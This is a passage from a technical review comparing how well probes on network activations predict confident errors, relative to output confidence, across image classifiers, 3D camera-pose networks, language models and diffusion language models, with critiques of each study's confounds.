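The method compares two measures of similarity between images, one based on a neural network's features and the other on the nouns in human-written captions. If an image is most similar to airplanes by its captions but to birds by its features, a confident prediction of "bird" is suspect. People then label the most suspect images, and the classifier is retrained with those labels added.

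This method can flag an isolated mistake, but it needs captions for every image under review, and Han and colleagues used five per image. Someone who captions a photograph of an airplane has practically labelled it, so captioning every image removes much of the benefit of choosing which ones to label.

The adversarial distance also scores each image separately and needs no captions, but it can detect only wrong predictions that are unusually easy to flip. If mistakes occur at random among equally confident predictions, no search method can be expected to beat random sampling.

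## Comparing predictability at equal confidence

Researchers can test whether confident mistakes occur at random by running a probe on predictions with roughly equal confidence. Even a band from 91% to 99% is too wide to treat as equal. If a calibrated classifier makes half of its predictions in that band at 91% confidence and half at 99%, predicting mistakes from confidence alone gives an AUROC of 0.71, so a probe has to exceed that.

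### Image classifiers

Most of the classifier studies described so far, including those of LogitDynamics and Shin and Kim's CANARY, report one figure for all predictions, so readers can't tell whether the gains come from confident or borderline predictions.

Kalita and Singh tested their consistency score, which doesn't use the activations, on predictions with at least 90% confidence. Its AUROC there was 0.692, below the margin's 0.773. Some of the 0.692 may also reflect confidence itself, because the score depends partly on how far the confidence moves when the image changes, and a nearly saturated confidence can hardly move.

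Gogulapati's results hint indirectly at how a score that uses internal representations performs. Adding the feature distance to confidence and entropy raised the AURC by 59%, from 0.00856 to 0.01357. AURC penalises confident mistakes most heavily, so any confident mistakes that the distance helped flag did not make up for the mistakes it caused to be ranked as more reliable.

The more direct tests of activations at equal confidence come from other kinds of network.

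### A probe that detects wrong camera positions

VGGT is a network that computes a scene's shape and the camera positions from photographs. It gives a confidence for each 3D point but not for the camera positions. In *Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?*, Srinivasan and Nordström (2026) trained a probe on the frozen network's activations to predict when the camera positions are wrong.

The test used 903 difficult pairs of images, such as an aerial view and a ground view of the same gate. People had marked about 11 matching points on each pair. Given two camera positions, a point in one image must appear somewhere on a particular line in the other, so the distance between the marked point and that line measures the error. A pair counted as a failure if the median distance exceeded 50 pixels, about 5% of the image width. VGGT failed on 34.9% of the pairs.

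The probe was a logistic regression on the activations, averaged over each pair and compressed to 128 numbers. The pairs came from 97 categories, and the probe was tested only on categories it had not been trained on. Over all pairs, it had an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.797 for VGGT's point confidence. Srinivasan and Nordström divided the pairs into quarters by that confidence. The failure rates below for the two middle quarters are calculated from the other figures they report.

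| Pairs | Failure rate | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident quarter | 64% | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Second quarter | about 51% | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Third quarter | about 18% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Most confident quarter | 6% | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Most confident half | 12.2% | 0.699 | 0.900 |

The probe predicted failures far better than confidence did at every confidence level. Its lower AUROC in the most confident quarter is based on about 14 failures, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.07, so the drop may be due to chance. The estimates for the most confident half are more precise, with 95% intervals of 0.854 to 0.942 for the probe and 0.612 to 0.778 for confidence.

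The gap was even larger for a second network, π³, which failed on 27.3% of the pairs in its most confident half. Within that half, the network's confidence predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.528, compared with 0.927 for the probe.

### What VGGT's probe may be detecting

Several controls rule out simple explanations for the main probe's performance. Probes trained on shuffled labels had an AUROC of 0.516, and predictions from image size and shape alone had 0.498. VGGT first processes each image separately, and probes on those layers never exceeded 0.652, so how difficult each photograph looks on its own does not fully explain the result. The signal appears midway through the layers that combine the two views, where the AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.93 within four blocks.

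Another possibility is that the probe detects pairs with little overlap. Srinivasan and Nordström checked this on photographs of landmarks without retraining the probe. Among pairs that barely overlapped, the probe detected large rotation errors with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.792 for confidence and 0.757 for the true amount of overlap. There were only 20 such errors.

The comparison still favours the probe in an important way, because VGGT's confidence concerns the 3D points and was not trained to predict errors in the camera positions. An image classifier's confidence is the probability of the answer being tested. A probe may therefore find much more information that the confidence misses in VGGT than in an image classifier.

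For VGGT, the closest equivalent to a model trained on all the logits is a model trained on everything VGGT outputs, including the camera positions. Its AUROC over all pairs was 0.777, lower than the 0.797 of point confidence alone, which was one of its inputs. The model evidently used the outputs poorly, and a better one might close part of the gap. Srinivasan and Nordström report this baseline for VGGT only over all pairs, not for the confident half.

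They also did not train a separate network to predict failures from the image pairs, so the probe may partly measure how hard a pair is for any network. The failure labels for VGGT and π³ matched on 81% of pairs, compared with about 55% expected from their failure rates alone.

On indoor scenes, the original probe detected rotation errors with an AUROC of 0.795 but did slightly worse than guessing (0.44–0.48) on a larger group of failures, mostly errors in the direction of movement between nearby cameras. A new probe trained on indoor scenes detected these failures with an AUROC of about 0.91, so the activations did contain the information, but along an activation direction that the original probe had not learned.

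### Confident wrong answers from language models

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested five base language models, and versions of them trained further to follow instructions, on 22,267 factual questions. They measured an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The base models gave 38 to 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, and the instruction-tuned versions gave 560 to 2,061. Two annotators checked 500 of these answers and confirmed that 98.6% were false, so errors in the answer key explain very few of them.

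To see how confident answers form, Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final vocabulary layer to the activations of earlier layers:

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the activation at layer $l$, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and $W_U$ contains the weights used to score each token in the vocabulary. The result is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

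Right and wrong answers developed similarly across the layers. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the token the model eventually output moved into first place and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average for wrong answers and 27.3 for right ones. In Qwen3-8B, the average was layer 35.3 of 36 for both. For both groups, the margin between the top two tokens stayed near zero through most of the network and then rose steeply. Huang and colleagues conclude that the representations of confident mistakes "exhibit no early warning signal".

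That conclusion goes too far. They chose both groups for high final confidence, which forces the paths to end in similar places. They also reduced the vocabulary scores at each layer to a few numbers, such as the leading token, the margin and the entropy. A signal in other directions would not show up in these numbers. For example, the two-class toy classifier from earlier gives two photographs the same margin, so the logit lens would show no difference between them, even though one prediction is far more reliable.

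In a better test, reported in an appendix to the same paper, Huang and colleagues trained linear probes to separate 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident wrong ones, using three versions of Mistral-7B. The AUROC was 0.73–0.74 at layer 8 and 0.80–0.82 at layer 31, so the activations seem to contain information about confident errors even in early layers.

For comparison, several output scores were tested on 500 right and 500 wrong answers from the instruction-tuned Mistral, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.661, and final-layer entropy had one of 0.686. Agreement among ten sampled answers had an AUROC of only 0.535, because the model tended to repeat its confident mistakes.

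The probes appear to score about 0.12 higher, but the two tests used different samples and mostly different versions of the model. It is also unclear where all the wrong answers in the probes' data came from, because Huang and colleagues count fewer than 2,000 confident errors for two of the three versions.

The probes may also have learned to recognise obscure questions. One of the two question sets, PopQA, asks about many little-known people and works. It accounted for 72% of the instruction-tuned Mistral's confident errors but only 50% of its confident correct answers. If the probes' examples had the same mix, a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.61 just by recognising which set a question came from. The right control would be a model given only the question, like the one that beat most of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes on new trivia questions.

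### When almost every answer is confident

Diffusion language models start with hidden positions and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing one token after another. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) tested one of these models, LLaDA 8B, on grade-school mathematics problems. Swapping some letters in the problems reduced its accuracy from 56% to 37%, but its mean confidence fell only from 98.8% to 98.2%.

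They trained a logistic regression on 200 problems, using hidden states averaged over the answer's tokens. On 400 other problems with swapped letters, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.665, compared with 0.575 for confidence. They did not divide the answers into confidence bands, but 99.2% of LLaDA's errors had a confidence above 0.95, so this is largely a test of confident mistakes.

Yadav and colleagues ran the same test on LLaMA 3 8B, an ordinary language model, where only 2.2% of errors had confidence above 0.95. The probe raised AUROC from 0.628 to 0.721, a gain of 0.093, almost the same as LLaDA's 0.090. The two models differ greatly at the fixed threshold mostly because their confidence is scaled differently. Temperature scaling reduced the share of LLaDA's errors above 0.95 from 99.2% to 0.4% without changing the order of its answers. With thresholds matched between the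 models, 78% of LLaDA's errors and 75% of LLaMA's were above the threshold.

Ten simpler scores, such as token entropy and answer length, stayed below 0.59 on LLaDA, so the hidden states added information that these scores lacked. Some of that information concerned the question, since in a further test a probe on the question's hidden states alone reached 0.647. Adding the answer's hidden states raised this to 0.720.

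Results on other tasks were mixed, with the probe helping on five of eleven and lowering the AUROC by 0.070 on one. Where a second run is feasible, comparing LLaDA's answer with one extra sampled answer also works better than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.711.

### Detecting an error in the question

A probe can detect an error inserted into a calculation without detecting the model's own mistakes. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave language models chains of two to four arithmetic steps and changed the answer to an earlier step, for example by adding one or multiplying it by ten. A linear probe distinguished altered chains from correct ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, while no score based on the output probabilities exceeded 0.70.

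The same probe could not predict which altered chains would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47–0.53). When Goel and colleagues had the models redo the altered step, the probe raised far fewer alarms, but accuracy did not improve.

These figures are weak evidence for or against hidden signals of failure. The high AUROC is for detecting an error that the researchers planted in the input. In the failure test, every chain contained a planted error, so a probe trained to detect planted errors was unlikely to separate one chain from another. A probe trained directly on wrong final answers might have done better.

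### Neighbours of borderline cases

The small software library *DillanJC/geometric_safety_features* computes seven geometric features from an embedding's nearest neighbours, such as how much their distances vary. Its developer claims that these features help most with borderline cases. The developer divided cases into safe, borderline and unsafe zones by the model's confidence. Adding the features increased the explained variance by 3.8% in the borderline zone and 0.8% in the safe zone.

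But the features' stated purpose is to detect "high-uncertainty regions", not errors. All borderline cases are somewhat uncertain, and measuring how uncertain they are may not help separate the wrong predictions from the right ones. The library's release notes also give other figures, an improvement of 12.5% for borderline cases and 11.4% for unsafe ones, which would mean the features help only slightly more in the borderline zone. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that borderline *mistakes* are easier to predict.

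### Committed and persistent failures

A language model that reasons at length can go wrong by settling on a bad approach early or by staying unsure to the end. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) call these committed failure and persistent uncertainty in *How Language Models Fail*. Using only the probabilities of the output tokens, they computed ten features, such as the mean and maximum entropy, over the first 128 to 2,048 tokens of each solution and trained a logistic regression on them to predict wrong answers.

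A combination of model and benchmark counted as "committed" if some early part of the solutions predicted mistakes better than the whole text did, and as "persistent" if the whole text always did better. Of 23 combinations, 14 were committed and 9 persistent.

The evidence for two distinct modes is thin. In the committed group, reading only the early part improved the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.013 on average, and Thoria and colleagues chose the best of several lengths, which tends to inflate the gain. They also present the positive gain in all 14 committed combinations as a successful prediction, but a combination was labeled committed only if its gain was positive.

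Committed failures also differ from confident mistakes. The label describes a whole combination of model and benchmark, and a model can settle on an approach early but still assign a low probability to its final answer. The distinction may still matter for probes because it suggests the best place to read the activations could vary by task.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Task | Confidence cut | Result | Possible confound |
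|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalita and Singh | Image classification | At least 90% | AUROC 0.692 for consistency, 0.773 for the margin | About 15 mistakes per run; no activations |
| Srinivasan and Nordström | Camera positions | Most confident half | AUROC 0.900 for the probe, 0.699 for confidence | Confidence describes 3D points, not cameras |
| Huang and colleagues, logit lens | Factual questions | At least 95% | Similar paths for right and wrong answers | Only a few summary numbers per layer |
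| Huang and colleagues, probes | Factual questions | At least 95% | AUROC 0.73–0.82 for probes, 0.686 for the best output score | Different samples and versions; obscure questions |
| Yadav and colleagues | Maths problems with swapped letters | None, but 99.2% of errors above 95% | AUROC 0.665 for the probe, 0.575 for confidence | Hard questions |
| Goel and colleagues | Arithmetic with a planted error | None | AUROC above 0.98 for planted errors, 0.47–0.53 for wrong answers | Probe never trained on wrong answers |
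| *DillanJC/geometric_safety_features* | Detecting uncertainty | Three zones | Larger gain in the borderline zone | Does not predict errors |
| Thoria and colleagues | Reasoning problems | None | Gain of 0.013 from reading only the early part | Labels depend on the result; no activations |

The gains are largest for networks whose confidence was a poor guide to the error being predicted. VGGT gives no confidence for its camera positions. A language model's token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which can differ greatly from how likely the answer is to be true. The instruction-tuned Mistral gave 5,537 answers with at least 95% confidence, and only 74.6% of them were right.

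An image classifier learns its probabilities from the same kind of labels that are later used to check its predictions. On images similar to its training data, these probabilities may leave little room for improvement. If so, the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues implies that a probe can add little to them when predicting the classifier's mistakes.

Another difference is that VGGT failed on about 315 of the 903 pairs, which gives roughly four times as many mistakes as Gogulapati had for fitting an error predictor to an image classifier.

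### Are confident or borderline mistakes easier to predict?

The VGGT study is the only one here that reports a probe's results at several levels of confidence. Its probe beat confidence by 0.43 in the least confident quarter and by 0.25 in the most confident one. The first margin is larger partly because confidence did worse than guessing in that quarter.

The probes by Orgad and colleagues did worse on repeated wrong answers, and the main probe by Subhnil and colleagues did worse on solutions that had become unrecoverable. Both results suggest that firmly held mistakes are harder to detect, but neither study held confidence fixed. The nearly equal gains for LLaDA and LLaMA suggest no difference, but they compare two models rather than two bands within one model.

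None of these results suggests that confident mistakes are *easier* to detect from the activations. The blind spot at one half doesn't affect these results, because they come from predicting failures rather than squared loss.

At the same AUROC, flags on confident predictions are less reliable because a smaller share of those predictions are mistakes. VGGT's probe had an AUROC of 0.90 both in the least confident quarter and in the most confident half. If the scores of failures and successes follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches 80% of the failures also flags 17% of the successes. In the least confident quarter, where 64% of pairs fail, about 90% of the flags would be correct. In the most confident half, where 12.2% fail, only about 40% of the flags would be correct.

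Testing this on an image classifier would require many confident mistakes. With 200 mistakes in a band, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02. A calibrated classifier makes that many mistakes in 4,000 predictions at 95% confidence, or in 20,000 at 99%. The probe would also have to beat a model trained on all the logits within the same band. None of the studies in the table makes this comparison.
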